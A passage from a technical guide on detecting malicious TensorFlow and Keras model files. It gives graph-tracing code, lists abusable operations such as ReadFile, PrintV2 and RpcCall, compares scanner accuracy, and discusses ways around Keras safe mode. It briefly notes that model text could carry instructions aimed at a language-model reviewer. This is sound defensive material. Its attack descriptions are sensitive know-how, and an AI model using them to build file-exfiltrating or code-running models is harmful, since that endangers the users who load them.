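    yield None, [], graph.node, []               # the main graph
    for f in graph.library.function:
        yield (f.signature.name, [a.name for a in f.signature.input_arg],
               f.node_def, list(f.ret.values()))

model = SavedModel()
model.ParseFromString(Path("copy/saved_model.pb").read_bytes())
for meta in model.meta_graphs:
    for place, _, nodes, _ in places(meta.graph_def):
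        for n in nodes:
            print(place or "main", n.name, n.op, list(n.input), strings(n))
    for a in meta.asset_file_def:
        print("ASSET", a.tensor_info.name, a.filename)
    for key in ("saved_model_main_op", "legacy_init_op"):
        if key in meta.collection_def:
            print("ON LOAD", list(meta.collection_def[key].node_list.value))
    key = "__saved_model_init_op"
    if key in meta.signature_def:
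        outputs = meta.signature_def[key].outputs.values()
        print("ON LOAD", [t.name for t in outputs])
```

A large model can have many thousands of nodes but far fewer operation types, so the inspector can start with a list of the distinct types. The inspector should build that list from the nodes, because the sender can edit the summary of operations that TensorFlow saves with the graph.

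Two published tools load the model before they list anything, which an inspector should avoid. JFrog's script calls `tf.saved_model.load`, then looks for `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` in the functions behind the model's signatures. It doesn't search the functions that those functions call, where TensorFlow 2 tends to put the main computation. It also stops with an error at the first match, because it stores the operation's inputs under one variable name and prints another. The second tool is TensorFlow's own `saved_model_cli`. In an older version of its source code (TensorFlow, 2017), the routine that lists a model's functions may load the whole model.

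### Tracing paths and addresses

Once a file or network operation turns up, the inspector works backwards through its inputs to the constants that supply its path or address. Three details of the format affect how to do this:

- An input such as `path:output:0` means the first item of the output called `output` from the node `path`. Only the part before the first colon is needed to find the node.
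- An input that begins with `^` affects only the order in which nodes run. It carries no value, so a trace of values can skip it.
- Inside a function, an input may be one of the function's arguments. The trace then has to continue from every node that calls the function.

This code continues the script above:

```python
def source(text):
    return text.split(":")[0]

def inputs(node):
    return [source(i) for i in node.input if not i.startswith("^")]

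def called(node):
    names = [node.op]               # a function's name can serve as the type
    for a in node.attr.values():
        names += [a.func.name, *(f.name for f in a.list.func)]
    return names

def trace(graph, place, name):
    index = {p: (args, {n.name: n for n in nodes}, ret)
             for p, args, nodes, ret in places(graph)}
    todo, seen = [(place, name)], set()
    while todo:
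        here = todo.pop()
        if here in seen:
            continue
        seen.add(here)
        place, name = here
        args, nodes, _ = index[place]
        if name in args:                         # continue at every caller
            for p, (_, others, _) in index.items():
                for n in others.values():
                    if place in called(n):
                        todo += [(p, i) for i in inputs(n)]
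            continue
        node = nodes[name]
        print(place or "main", name, node.op, strings(node))
        todo += [(place, i) for i in inputs(node)]
        for f in called(node):                   # enter any function it calls
            if f in index:
                todo += [(f, source(r)) for r in index[f][2]]
```

When the trace reaches a function's argument, it follows all of the caller's inputs, because their positions don't always match those of the function's arguments. An `If` node, for example, has its condition as an extra first input. The trace may print a few constants unrelated to the path, but it won't skip the right one.

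The entry for the steps that run on loading often names a `NoOp` node, which only waits for the nodes in its `^` inputs. The inspector should therefore follow those inputs too, and count every operation in any function those nodes call.

### A five-node example

The graph below reads a harmless word list and returns its contents. Three of its nodes are in the main graph, and the other two are in a library function, `read_words`, which takes the arguments `a` and `b`.

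| Place | Name | Type | Inputs | Text in attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main graph | `folder` | `Const` | | `/tmp/demo` |
| Main graph | `file` | `Const` | | `words.txt` |
| Main graph | `result` | `StatefulPartitionedCall` | `folder`, `file` | |
| `read_words` | `path` | `StringJoin` | `a`, `b` | `/` |
| `read_words` | `words` | `ReadFile` | `path:output:0` | |

A tool that checked only the main graph would find two constants and a function call. The full list includes `ReadFile`, so the inspector runs `trace(meta.graph_def, "read_words", "words")`:

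```
read_words words ReadFile []
read_words path StringJoin [b'/']
main file Const [b'words.txt']
main folder Const [b'/tmp/demo']
```

The trace goes back from `words` to `path`, which joins the function's two arguments with a slash. Only `result` calls the function, and it passes in the two constants. `StringJoin` joins its inputs in order, `folder` and then `file`, so the model reads `/tmp/demo/words.txt`. The full path isn't stored anywhere in the model file, so a text search for it would find nothing.

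The inspector also needs to know where the file's contents go. A second trace, starting from `result`, enters the function and reaches `words`, so the contents become the model's output. That is fine for a word list, but if the file were a private key on a prediction server, anyone allowed to query the model could read it. Running the same trace from every operation that writes a file or sends data will show whether the model copies a local file somewhere else.

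Some traces end without a constant. A `Placeholder` node means the value comes from outside the graph, usually from the user or the loader. JFrog notes that many legitimate models use `ReadFile` to read input data from a path the user supplies. A `MatchingFiles` node finds files that fit a pattern, so the exact path depends on the machine, but the pattern is normally in a constant. If the trace passes through a decoding operation such as `DecodeBase64`, the inspector has to decode the text separately. JFrog's sample uses this encoding to hide the text it writes, which decodes to `echo pwnd`.

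Variables are harder to check because their values are stored in the `variables` directory rather than `saved_model.pb`. TensorFlow's security policy warns that if a model builds a file path from a text variable, a malicious set of saved values could change which file it opens. An attacker can do this by replacing the `variables` directory, without changing the graph. Variables normally hold numbers, so a file path built from a variable is a reason to reject the model.

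### Sorting the operations

| Kind | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pure computation | `MatMul`, `Reshape`, `StringJoin` | Accept |
| File access | `ReadFile`, `WriteFile`, `MatchingFiles`, `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2`, `SaveV2`, `RestoreV2` | Trace the path |
| Network access | `RpcClient`, `RpcCall`, `DebugIdentityV3` | Trace the address and the data |
| Calls into Python | `PyFunc`, `PyFuncStateless`, `EagerPyFunc` | Ask for a version without them |
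| Custom operations | Any type that is neither standard nor a function in the library | Find and review the code |

Whether an operation accesses a file or the network depends partly on the path or address it is given. Many TensorFlow builds accept cloud storage addresses beginning with `gs://` wherever they accept a file path, so `ReadFile` can make a network request. The `DebugIdentity` operations, which developers use to record values while debugging, send their data to the addresses in their `debug_urls` attribute, which can refer to a server or a local file.

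An attribute can also make a normally harmless operation write to a file. `PrintV2` normally prints to the screen or a log, but its `output_stream` attribute can name a file. Layerfault's *tensorflow filesystem write*, a harmless model for testing scanners, uses `PrintV2` with a `file://` address. A scanner that looks only for `WriteFile` would miss it.

Custom operations come from compiled libraries outside TensorFlow. The graph contains only the operation's name and settings, and TensorFlow can't run it until the user has loaded the library. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* explains that the company's scanner, Guardian, reports every nonstandard operation because its code could do anything. The page also describes legitimate uses, such as new algorithms and field-specific operations. Text models, for example, often need operations from the TensorFlow Text library. The inspector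 can compare each operation's type with the list in `ops.pbtxt`, a file in TensorFlow's source code, and should treat any library that comes with the model as a separate program.

### File operations in honest models

Many ordinary SavedModels contain `SaveV2`, `RestoreV2` and `MergeV2Checkpoints`, because TensorFlow uses these operations to save and restore weights. Ali and Case found that the scanner ModelAudit reported these operations in attack models and gave identical findings for harmless models that contained them. The names alone are therefore weak evidence that a model is malicious.

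In an ordinary model, a checkpoint operation's file path traces back to a placeholder that the loader fills in, sometimes with a short default such as `model`. A fixed path to another folder needs an explanation, since `SaveV2` can overwrite a file and `RestoreV2` can read one.

TensorFlow's saving code also leaves the pattern `^s3://.*` in the graphs of many harmless models, where it is used to check whether the save path is in Amazon's cloud storage. A plain text search would report the pattern as a network address, but a trace shows that it is only part of a comparison.

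Word lists are another common reason for file access. Models that process text may use `InitializeTableFromTextFileV2` to fill a lookup table from a file in the `assets` directory. An entry in `asset_file_def` pairs the node that supplies the path with a file name, and TensorFlow builds the full path when it loads the model. The inspector should check that the named file is in the package and that the name is relative and contains no `..`. If the operation reads from anywhere else, it could be copying a private file into the model's memory.

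### Searching TensorFlow for hidden capabilities

`ReadFile` and `WriteFile` are easy to look for because their names describe what they do. Two research teams have searched TensorFlow for operations with less descriptive names.

In *My model is malware to you*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described an attack called TensorAbuse. They searched for persistent APIs, which are TensorFlow functions whose operations remain in a saved model, and used a language model to classify what each one can do. In TensorFlow 2.15.0 they identified 1,083 persistent APIs with five main capabilities, including file access and network messaging. They used 20 of these APIs to create five building blocks for attacks.

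Zhu and colleagues used these building blocks to make four demonstration models. One leaks a file, one exposes the user's IP address, one runs arbitrary code and one gives the attacker access to a command shell. In their tests, Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the four. Ali and Case name `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` and `DebugIdentityV3` among the operations that such attacks abuse. The first normally reads training data in blocks of equal size, but it can read any file the process can open. Digregorio and colleagues classify these attacks as acting during inference, so loading such a model might not reveal anything unusual.

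According to Ali and Case, Zhu and colleagues propose a defence that parses the graph, identifies operations an attacker could exploit, and inspects their parameters for suspicious paths and network addresses. The trace above serves the same purpose. It depends on knowing which operations to start from, and the published counts are for one version of TensorFlow.

Nabeel and Starov, of Palo Alto Networks, ran a similar search on TensorFlow 2.18.0 with a language-model agent. The agent went through the source code one file at a time, and at each step it used the results so far to choose its next tool. One tool looked for functions whose operations TensorFlow saves, and another assessed whether such a function could read or write files, or send or receive data. The agent could also search TensorFlow's documentation and the web, where users sometimes describe behaviour that the documentation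 omits.

The researchers checked the results by hand and published seven examples:

| Capability | Functions |
|---|---|
| Read a file | `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2`, `InitializeTableFromTextFile` |
| Write a file | `SaveSlices`, `PrintV2` |
| Receive data | `rpc_client` |
| Send data | `rpc_call`, `DebugIdentity` |

The paper doesn't state how many functions the agent found in total or how often it was wrong. It reports that the agent sometimes failed to write working example code because these functions are rarely used, and it recommends that a person check each example. The list is good evidence that the seven functions deserve attention, but an inspector can't assume it is complete.

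### Python functions in the published examples

Nabeel and Starov built two demonstrations from these functions. One reads a file and sends its contents to a server, and the other downloads a program and saves it to disk. They had no operation that starts a program directly, so the second demonstration relies on a start-up file that the user's command shell will run later. An inspector should therefore treat a write to a start-up file as seriously as an instruction to run a program. The same applies to a write to the user's list of SSH keys, the target in JFrog's sample.

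Both demonstrations also use `tf.py_function`, which lets a graph call ordinary Python. The first uses it to convert the file's contents to text, and the second to handle the server's reply. These steps probably wouldn't work on another machine. `tf.py_function` creates an operation called `EagerPyFunc`, which holds only a label for a function in the running Python program. The function's code isn't saved in the graph. This would explain HiddenLayer's finding that the operation works only inside the program that invokes it. Nabeel and Starov describe a victim downloading and running the model but don't report testing it in a separate Python program, so it is unclear whether their examples work as published.

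This doubt doesn't apply to graph attacks in general. HiddenLayer's test models needed no Python, and Ali and Case ran all four TensorAbuse demonstrations and detected harmful behaviour in each.

A node that calls Python is still a reason to hold back an untrusted file. If the user's program has registered a function under the label that the node uses, TensorFlow could call that function with values from the model. Such a node has little use in a model meant for other people's machines, so asking the author to remove it should do no harm.

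### Asking a language model to review the graph

Nabeel and Starov propose using a language model to review saved models that have already passed an ordinary scan. The language model receives the whole graph and first checks whether each operation, given its settings, could read or write files or use the network. It then looks for suspicious sequences of operations. For example, `MatchingFiles` followed by `FixedLengthRecordDataset` and `DebugIdentity` would find a file, read it and send it elsewhere. Finally, it classifies the saved model as malicious or not and explains why.

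Checking sequences of operations has an advantage over matching names, since each operation in that example has an innocent use. But the paper gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how many attacks the review would miss or how many harmless models it would flag. For instance, a language model might well flag the checkpoint operations in ordinary SavedModels.

Nabeel and Starov load the model to extract its graph, which could run the initialisation steps before the review begins. The procedure should parse the protobuf instead, which gives the same information without that risk. The inspector can also make the text much shorter by leaving out operations known to be pure computation and supplying traces only for the rest. As with bytecode, the text could include instructions aimed at the language model, so the language model's explanation is best used as a guide to which nodes to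 read and shouldn't be enough to approve a file.

### Denylists and allowlists

The older version of `saved_model_cli` can scan a model against a denylist of three operations: `WriteFile`, `ReadFile` and `PrintV2`. Only `PrintV2` is among Nabeel and Starov's seven examples. JFrog's script, which checks for two operation names, would match none of the seven. Palo Alto Networks also gives `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` as examples of standard operations that attackers can exploit. Its *PAIT TF 302* describes a separate "suspicious" category for operations that can read files.

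A longer denylist would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless models. Ali and Case argue that blocking TensorFlow's own functions is impractical because harmless models depend on them, and that the same function can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks hidden in model structure, calls for allowlists of operations, along with isolated loading for untrusted files. As with Keras classes, an allowlist sends anything unfamiliar to a reviewer. On its own, a list of pure computation would stop most ordinary models at their checkpoint operations. A few conditional entries solve this by checking the arguments as well as the name:

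| Operation | Accept without review if |
|---|---|
| `SaveV2`, `RestoreV2`, `MergeV2Checkpoints` | The path traces to the placeholder that the loader fills in |
| `InitializeTableFromTextFileV2` | The path traces to a file in the package's `assets` directory |
| `PrintV2` | `output_stream` is the screen or a log |

An organisation can build this list from its own models, as with Keras classes, and read TensorFlow's documentation for each operation before adding it.

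Even a graph that passes an allowlist check can exploit a bug in TensorFlow. Many mathematical operations are written in C++, and researchers have repeatedly found ones that crash or corrupt memory when they receive inputs of an unexpected shape or size. Checking operation names doesn't protect against this, so users should run approved models on an up-to-date version of TensorFlow.

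## What automated scanners check and how accurate they are

Model hubs receive far more files than people can read, so they rely on scanners, programs that apply fixed rules to each file. Most scanners use static inspection and look for the same features a human inspector would, such as Lambda layers and file operations. They are better at finding these features than at judging whether one is harmful in a particular model, and their reports don't always distinguish a clean file from one the scanner couldn't read.

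### What each scanner looks for

ModelScan, a free command-line tool from Protect AI, checks model files for unsafe operations. According to Ali and Case, it handles HDF5, SavedModel and pickle files, and compares their contents with predefined lists of functions, imports and operations. TrustThink's *ModelScan* (2026), a software catalogue entry, says the tool also identifies executable Lambda layers.

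ModelAudit, Promptfoo's open-source scanner, checks files without loading the model and has more than 40 scanners for different file types. Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* lists Lambda layers among the things ModelAudit checks for. Promptfoo says the tool also searches SavedModels for calls into Python and for operations that access files or run system commands.

Hugging Face scans every upload. When Digregorio and colleagues studied it in 2025, it used four scanners: the general antivirus program ClamAV, the pickle scanner Picklescan, and commercial model scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Each model's page showed the most severe label that any of the scanners gave it. None of the four other hubs in the study, including Kaggle and Keras Hub, documented any scanning of models.

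| Scanner | Checks in Keras architectures | Checks in SavedModel graphs |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Lambda layers | File operations such as `ReadFile`; network operations such as `RpcCall` |
| ModelAudit | Lambda layers, custom objects | Python calls, file access, system commands, custom operations |
| Guardian (Protect AI) | Lambda layers and their code; layers that aren't part of Keras | File operations, nonstandard operations |
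| JFrog | Code in Lambda layers; references to dangerous functions | `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`, with their paths |
| Picklescan | None, as it reads only pickle data | None |
| ClamAV | None specific to models | None specific to models |

Guardian has separate rules for the presence of a Lambda layer and for its code. According to Palo Alto Networks' Guardian documentation, PAIT-KERAS-100 applies when a model has a Lambda layer but Guardian has found no malicious code in it. PAIT-KERAS-101 covers potentially malicious code, and PAIT-KERAS-102 covers "suspicious" code, which could expose the contents of files when combined with another technique. Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models* (2024), a sample scan report, shows a verdict of "Suspicious" for PAIT-KERAS-100 and "Unsafe" for PAIT-KERAS-101.

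A "suspicious" verdict may mean only that the model contains a Lambda layer. Palo Alto Networks' *keras-io / siamese-contrastive* (2024) reports this verdict, based only on PAIT-KERAS-100, for a model from the `keras-io` account on Hugging Face. Siamese models compare two inputs, often using a Lambda layer to calculate the distance between them.

JFrog's rules for Lambda layers cover only malicious code. The company says it extracts and decompiles the functions in `.keras` archives, HDF5 files and SavedModels to check whether they are harmful. JFrog's *Machine Learning Model Threat Categories* also lists ZIP-based models that try to write outside their target folder, and models that can't run code when loaded but contain suspicious code as text.

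### What "no issue" can mean

A scanner may report no problem either because nothing in the file matched its rules or because it has no rules for that format. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious models in the Skops format, which stores scikit-learn models in ZIP archives. None of Hugging Face's scanners supported the format. Guardian reported "No issue", JFrog reported "not a model", and Hugging Face labelled both models "Safe".

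Picklescan can wrongly report that a file is "not a pickle". Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one malicious pickle file under several names. Picklescan flagged it when the name ended in `.h5`, `.onnx`, `.pkl` or `.pt`, but reported "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.json`, `.skops` or `.keras`. For a genuine Keras model the message is normally correct, but it doesn't show whether any Lambda layers are safe, because Keras saves their functions with marshal rather than pickle.

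A scanner may not run every check on every format it supports. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats* (2025) lists `.keras` archives, HDF5 files, Keras JSON files, Keras metadata and SavedModels. But the Guardian scanner's rule for custom layers, PAIT-KERAS-301, applies only to `.keras` archives. A clean result for an HDF5 file therefore doesn't show that Guardian checked its layer names against the list of standard layers.

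Scripts that run scanners can also approve files that weren't scanned. ModelScan returns exit code 0 when it finds no vulnerabilities, 1 when it finds some, 2 when the scan fails and 3 when it supports none of the files. A script that rejects only code 1 would accept files whose scan failed or that ModelScan doesn't support. ModelScan may also return 0 for a package with several files after skipping some of them. According to Socket's copy of the documentation, the `--show-skipped` option lists the skipped files.

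An inspector can check whether a scanner supports a file format by scanning a harmless model saved in that format. For example, a scanner meant to flag every Lambda layer should flag a model whose Lambda layer only halves its input. If it reports no issue, its clean results for that format are little evidence that a file is safe. The test model should be saved with the same Keras version as the suspicious model, because the encoding of Lambda layers has changed between versions.

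Users may trust a scanner's "clean" label more than they should. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would be more comfortable loading models from a hub with built-in scanners.

### A test of Hugging Face's scanners

Digregorio and colleagues also uploaded eight Keras files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. Four were malicious and opened a command shell. The researchers didn't disguise the code, and they ran the test several weeks after the flaws it used had become public. ClamAV reported "No issue" for all eight files and Picklescan reported "not a pickle", so only the two specialist scanners affected the final labels:

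| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.keras`, outside function used as a layer (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, Lambda layer that calls Keras functions (CVE-2025-9906) | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| HDF5, malicious Lambda code | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, malicious Lambda code | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HDF5, harmless Lambda code | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
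| `.keras`, harmless Lambda code | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HDF5, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| `.keras`, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Both specialist scanners, Guardian and JFrog, flagged the Lambda layers that did nothing. Guardian's "Suspicious" verdict follows its documented rule. JFrog's verdict was "Unsafe", although its documentation says it decompiles the function and judges the contents, which should have cleared these layers. JFrog gave the same label to all four files with embedded Lambda code, which is consistent with checking only whether such code is present.

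Guardian's most serious error was passing the `.keras` file with malicious Lambda code. Misjudging the code can't fully explain this, because PAIT-KERAS-100 should have flagged the layer even if Guardian classified its function as harmless. Guardian did flag the harmless `.keras` file. Digregorio and colleagues don't explain why it missed the malicious one.

Guardian detected the CVE-2025-1550 file with its rule for custom layers. Hugging Face had announced new Guardian rules after the flaw became public, citing it as an example. JFrog missed the file. One of its current rules covers references to existing functions, but that rule may be newer than the test or may not cover a function used in place of a layer.

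The researchers tested only one file for each case, so the results show that these errors can happen but not how often. Both companies may also have changed their rules since 2025.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe different kinds of scanner error. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags:

```
precision = malicious files flagged / all files flagged
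recall    = malicious files flagged / all malicious files
```

A scanner can have perfect recall but poor precision if it flags everything, or perfect precision but poor recall if it flags only a single obvious attack.

In the Hugging Face test, five files received a final label of "Unsafe" and three of them were malicious, so precision was 60%. Four files in total were malicious, so recall was 75% if the file without a final label counts as a miss.

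Guardian and JFrog each flagged two of the four malicious files and two of the four harmless ones. Guardian caught the two attacks that used existing functions, and JFrog caught the two that used malicious bytecode. Both flagged the same two harmless files, so using the scanners together caught all four attacks without adding false alarms. With only four malicious files, one different result among them would change recall by 25 percentage points.

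### Measurements on larger collections

Ali and Case tested several static scanners while evaluating ModelShield, their own tool, which runs a model and records what it asks of the operating system. One of their tests used 84 malicious and 252 harmless files collected for the PickleBall project:

| Scanner | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
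| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 82% | 89% |
| Picklescan | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 83% | 94% |
| ModelAudit | 82 of 84 | 91 of 252 | 47% | 98% |

These files use pickle, so the results are only a rough guide to how accurate the scanners are on Keras and TensorFlow files. Many of the errors came from rules that have little to do with those formats. For instance, ModelScan raised its false alarms because it bans `getattr` in pickle files, although harmless models routinely use it. ModelAudit flagged ordinary collections of weights as a known PyTorch flaw.

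The ModelAudit result contrasts with Chhabria's claim in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* that Promptfoo, the tool's developer, tested it on thousands of real models with no false positives. The two tests may have used different versions of the program or different definitions of a false positive. It also isn't certain that both results concern the same program, because Ali and Case credit ModelAudit to Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, instead of Promptfoo.

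#### TensorFlow graphs

Ali and Case tested the scanners on TensorFlow graphs using the four TensorAbuse demonstrations. ModelScan 0.8.8 flagged the model that leaks a file and the one that gives an attacker shell access, because their graphs contained `RpcClient` or `RpcCall`. ModelAudit 0.2.45 flagged all four for their checkpoint operations. Both scanners also flagged harmless models for the same reasons, so Ali and Case didn't count any of these flags as detections. Picklescan and Fickling, another pickle scanner, don't support SavedModels.

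Rejecting all the flags may underrate ModelScan, because Ali and Case don't report how often harmless models contain `RpcCall`. If few do, ModelScan's alert would be a good reason to trace the address, even though the operation alone doesn't prove that a model is malicious.

ModelScan missed all four in Zhu and colleagues' earlier test, so its rules probably changed between the two tests. A published result may not apply to other versions of the same scanner.

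#### Models from public hubs

Ali and Case then ran all the static scanners on 10,000 public models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed 8 of them as malicious, a precision of 1.4%. The other 557 used functions on the scanners' denylists for ordinary purposes. Recall is unknown because the inspection covered only the flagged models.

False-alarm rates varied widely between the two collections. ModelAudit alone flagged 36% of the harmless PickleBall files, while all the scanners together flagged less than 6% of the 10,000 public models, probably in part because some of those models were in formats that can't contain code. A false-alarm rate measured on one collection may be badly wrong for another.

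In the full collection of 145,000 models, ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 12 of them, Picklescan 23 and ModelAudit 38. ModelAudit missed the other three because it did not finish scanning them. When Ali and Case examined the 41 models, Hugging Face's own scanning had flagged only six of them and some of the files in a seventh.

These detection rates probably understate how well scanners handle less specialised attacks. At least 24 of the 41 models have "bypass" in their names, often next to the name of a scanner, so they were probably made to demonstrate known gaps. The 41 also include only attacks that ModelShield detected, so any malicious models that every tool missed aren't counted.

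None of the 41 malicious models was in a TensorFlow or Keras format. The name of one, `keras-saveable-rce`, mentions Keras, but its format was pickle. This doesn't show that attackers avoid these formats, because only 0.8% of the scanned models, or about 1,160, used TensorFlow or Keras. If malicious files were as common among them as in the whole collection, the expected number would be:

```
1,160 × 41 / 145,000 ≈ 0.3
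```

Finding none is therefore unsurprising. If the 10,000-model test had the same mix of formats, it included only about 80 TensorFlow and Keras models, so its 1.4% precision mainly measures the performance of scanners for PyTorch and pickle files.

### Why rare malware produces mostly false alerts

Estimates of how many shared models are malicious range from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 2,000. Ali and Case cite work by Zhao and colleagues that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face, and they kept running ModelShield there until 19 August 2026. The table below also includes the 2026 survey by Digregorio and colleagues.

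| Survey | Malicious | Examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 91 | More than 705,000 | About 0.013% |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 41 | 145,000 | 0.028% |
| Digregorio and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | 77,974 | 0.029% |
| Ali and Case, later scans | 105 | 224,164 | 0.047% |

These surveys used different methods, and each counted only what its method could detect, so the true shares may be higher. Their figures cover all the formats their tools could examine, and nobody appears to have published a separate figure for TensorFlow and Keras.

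The share of malicious files in a collection is its base rate, and it strongly affects precision. Suppose that a scanner detects 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a collection like the 77,974 files above, it would produce:

```
true alerts:    0.95 × 23                 ≈ 22
false alerts:   0.01 × (77,974 - 23)      ≈ 780
precision:      22 / (22 + 780)           ≈ 2.7%
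```

The scanner would raise about 35 false alerts for each true one, even though it correctly clears 99% of harmless files. For half its alerts to be true, it could flag no more than about 1 in 3,500 harmless files.

Scanners have higher precision on test sets where malicious files are common. ModelScan's precision was 82% on the PickleBall files, one in four of which was malicious. With the same detection and false-alarm rates on the 77,974 files, it would produce about 21 true alerts and 4,950 false ones, a precision of 0.4%.

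Precision is higher when the files are more likely to be malicious. If 100 of 1,000 files from unknown senders were malicious, the scanner in the example would raise 95 true alerts and 9 false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be correct. Reviewers should therefore consider a file's source when judging an alert.

A clean result from that scanner would lower the chance that a file from the large collection is malicious from about 1 in 3,400 to about 1 in 67,000. This holds only if the scanner read the file and still detects 95% of the attacks in use, which may not be true of attacks designed to avoid it.

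Published figures for Guardian suggest a similar gap between alerts and confirmed attacks. Digregorio and colleagues cite an April 2025 report that Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That is about 3.7%, roughly a hundred times the share of malicious models in the surveys above. Many of these alerts were probably for harmless uses of features that can be dangerous, such as Lambda layers, rather than for actual attacks.

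An organisation can reduce false alerts by having a reviewer decode each Lambda function once and recording a hash of its full entry, including the defaults, closure and `arguments`, so that the scanner can skip exact copies. For graph operations, a follow-up check can trace paths and addresses before anyone sees the alert. JFrog recommends judging `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` by their arguments.

### What a fair test set would contain

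The published tests leave the accuracy of scanners on TensorFlow and Keras files largely unknown. A fair test would need HDF5 files, JSON files and `.keras` archives from both Keras 2 and Keras 3, as well as SavedModels with and without `keras_metadata.pb`.

The most useful test files would come in pairs that share a structure but differ in what they do. If a scanner flags both files in a pair, it is probably reacting to the presence of a feature. Suitable pairs include:

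| Feature | Harmless version | Version to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda code | Pads an image | Opens a decoy key file |
| Function in a `TextVectorization` layer | Splits text | Opens a decoy key file |
| Reference to an existing function | A standard activation function | A function that starts a program |
| `vocabulary` setting | A list of words | A path outside the package |
| Checkpoint operation | A path supplied by the loader | A fixed path to another folder |
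| HDF5 weights | Values stored in the file | Values read from a decoy file |

Each row needs many pairs, with variations such as nested layers and different encodings. Some synthetic test files already exist. For example, LayerFault's *format-keras-custom-lambda* belongs to a collection made for testing scanners and comes with a warning not to use it as a production model. Such files can show which features a scanner recognises, but not how often it raises false alarms on real models.

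Measuring a scanner's false alarm rate requires a large random sample of real models, including ones with custom layers, word lists and harmless Lambda functions. If a scanner raises no false alarms on 252 harmless files, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of files. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 3,500 would take about 10,500 harmless files with no false alarms.

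Testers also need to decide in advance what counts as malicious. At least 16 of PickleBall's 84 malicious files only print text, and Ali and Case found one with no malicious code. A static scanner gets credit for flagging the printing code, while a tool that looks for harmful behaviour is counted as missing a malicious file if it ignores that code. A separate label for harmless demonstrations would avoid this problem.

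Testers should count unsupported files, crashes and timeouts separately from clean results, and publish the scanner's version and the test date with the results. They should also keep some test files private, because developers can write rules for published files without improving how their scanners handle new attacks.

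## Restricted loading and runtime tracing when reading is not enough

Reading a model file can leave questions open, for example when part of a function is unreadable or a file path depends on the machine. A reviewer can then limit what Keras loads from the file, or run the model in isolation and record what it does. Keras has a built-in limit called safe mode.

### Safe mode

Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, which makes `load_model` raise an error if a `.keras` archive contains a Lambda layer with embedded bytecode. Earlier versions rebuilt embedded functions without any check.

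CVE-2024-3660 covers the lack of a check in those versions. Google considered this documented behaviour because TensorFlow's security policy already warned that models are programs. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles reports of software flaws, published an entry anyway to give users a clear reason to upgrade. Its *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) recommends version 2.13 or later, but warns that the new check doesn't cover HDF5 files or SavedModels.

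Keras 3 had the same gap for HDF5 files. It never passed the `safe_mode` setting to the code that reads that format, so an ordinary Lambda layer could run an attacker's code. NVD's *CVE-2025-9905 Detail* lists the flaw's severity as 7.3 out of 10.

When Digregorio and colleagues reported the flaw, Google's security team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", a barrier users can rely on to stop an attacker. It added that it didn't speak for the Keras developers, who accepted the report and extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3.

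Many users trust `safe_mode` more than Google does. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 practitioners, showing them two pieces of Keras code that differed only in this setting. Average comfort with loading a shared model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8, and four of those 8 were cybersecurity specialists. Some of the extra comfort is reasonable, because safe mode blocks the simplest attack on a `.keras` file. But the same study describes three ways around it, and about 90% of participants outside cybersecurity had no concern about code execution with it on. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contacts, so the figures may not represent all practitioners.

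Safe mode also blocks harmless functions. A Lambda layer that halves its input causes the same error as one that steals a password, and a user who needs the layer may turn safe mode off. Safe mode is worth leaving on for every load, but a model that loads without an error may still be malicious.

### Rebuilding the model and loading only the weights

A stronger approach is to ignore the sender's architecture and take only the weights from the file. The user writes the layers in Python or gets the code from a trusted source, so Keras never processes the entries that could contain or name a function. The `.keras` format makes this easy because the archive keeps the weights in a separate file, as Kovelamudi and Chollet explain in TensorFlow's guide to saving models.

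Suppose that a model has a `Dense` layer with 64 outputs, a Lambda layer that halves them and a second `Dense` layer with one output. The user could rebuild it like this:

```python
import keras

model = keras.Sequential([
    keras.Input((10,)),
    keras.layers.Dense(64, activation="relu"),
    keras.layers.Rescaling(0.5),            # replaces the Lambda layer
    keras.layers.Dense(1),
])
model.load_weights("copy.weights.h5")
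```

The user can read the layer types and sizes from `config.json` and write the model code by hand. Passing that file to `model_from_json` or `from_config` would reintroduce the risk, because Keras would rebuild whatever the file describes, including any malicious layers.

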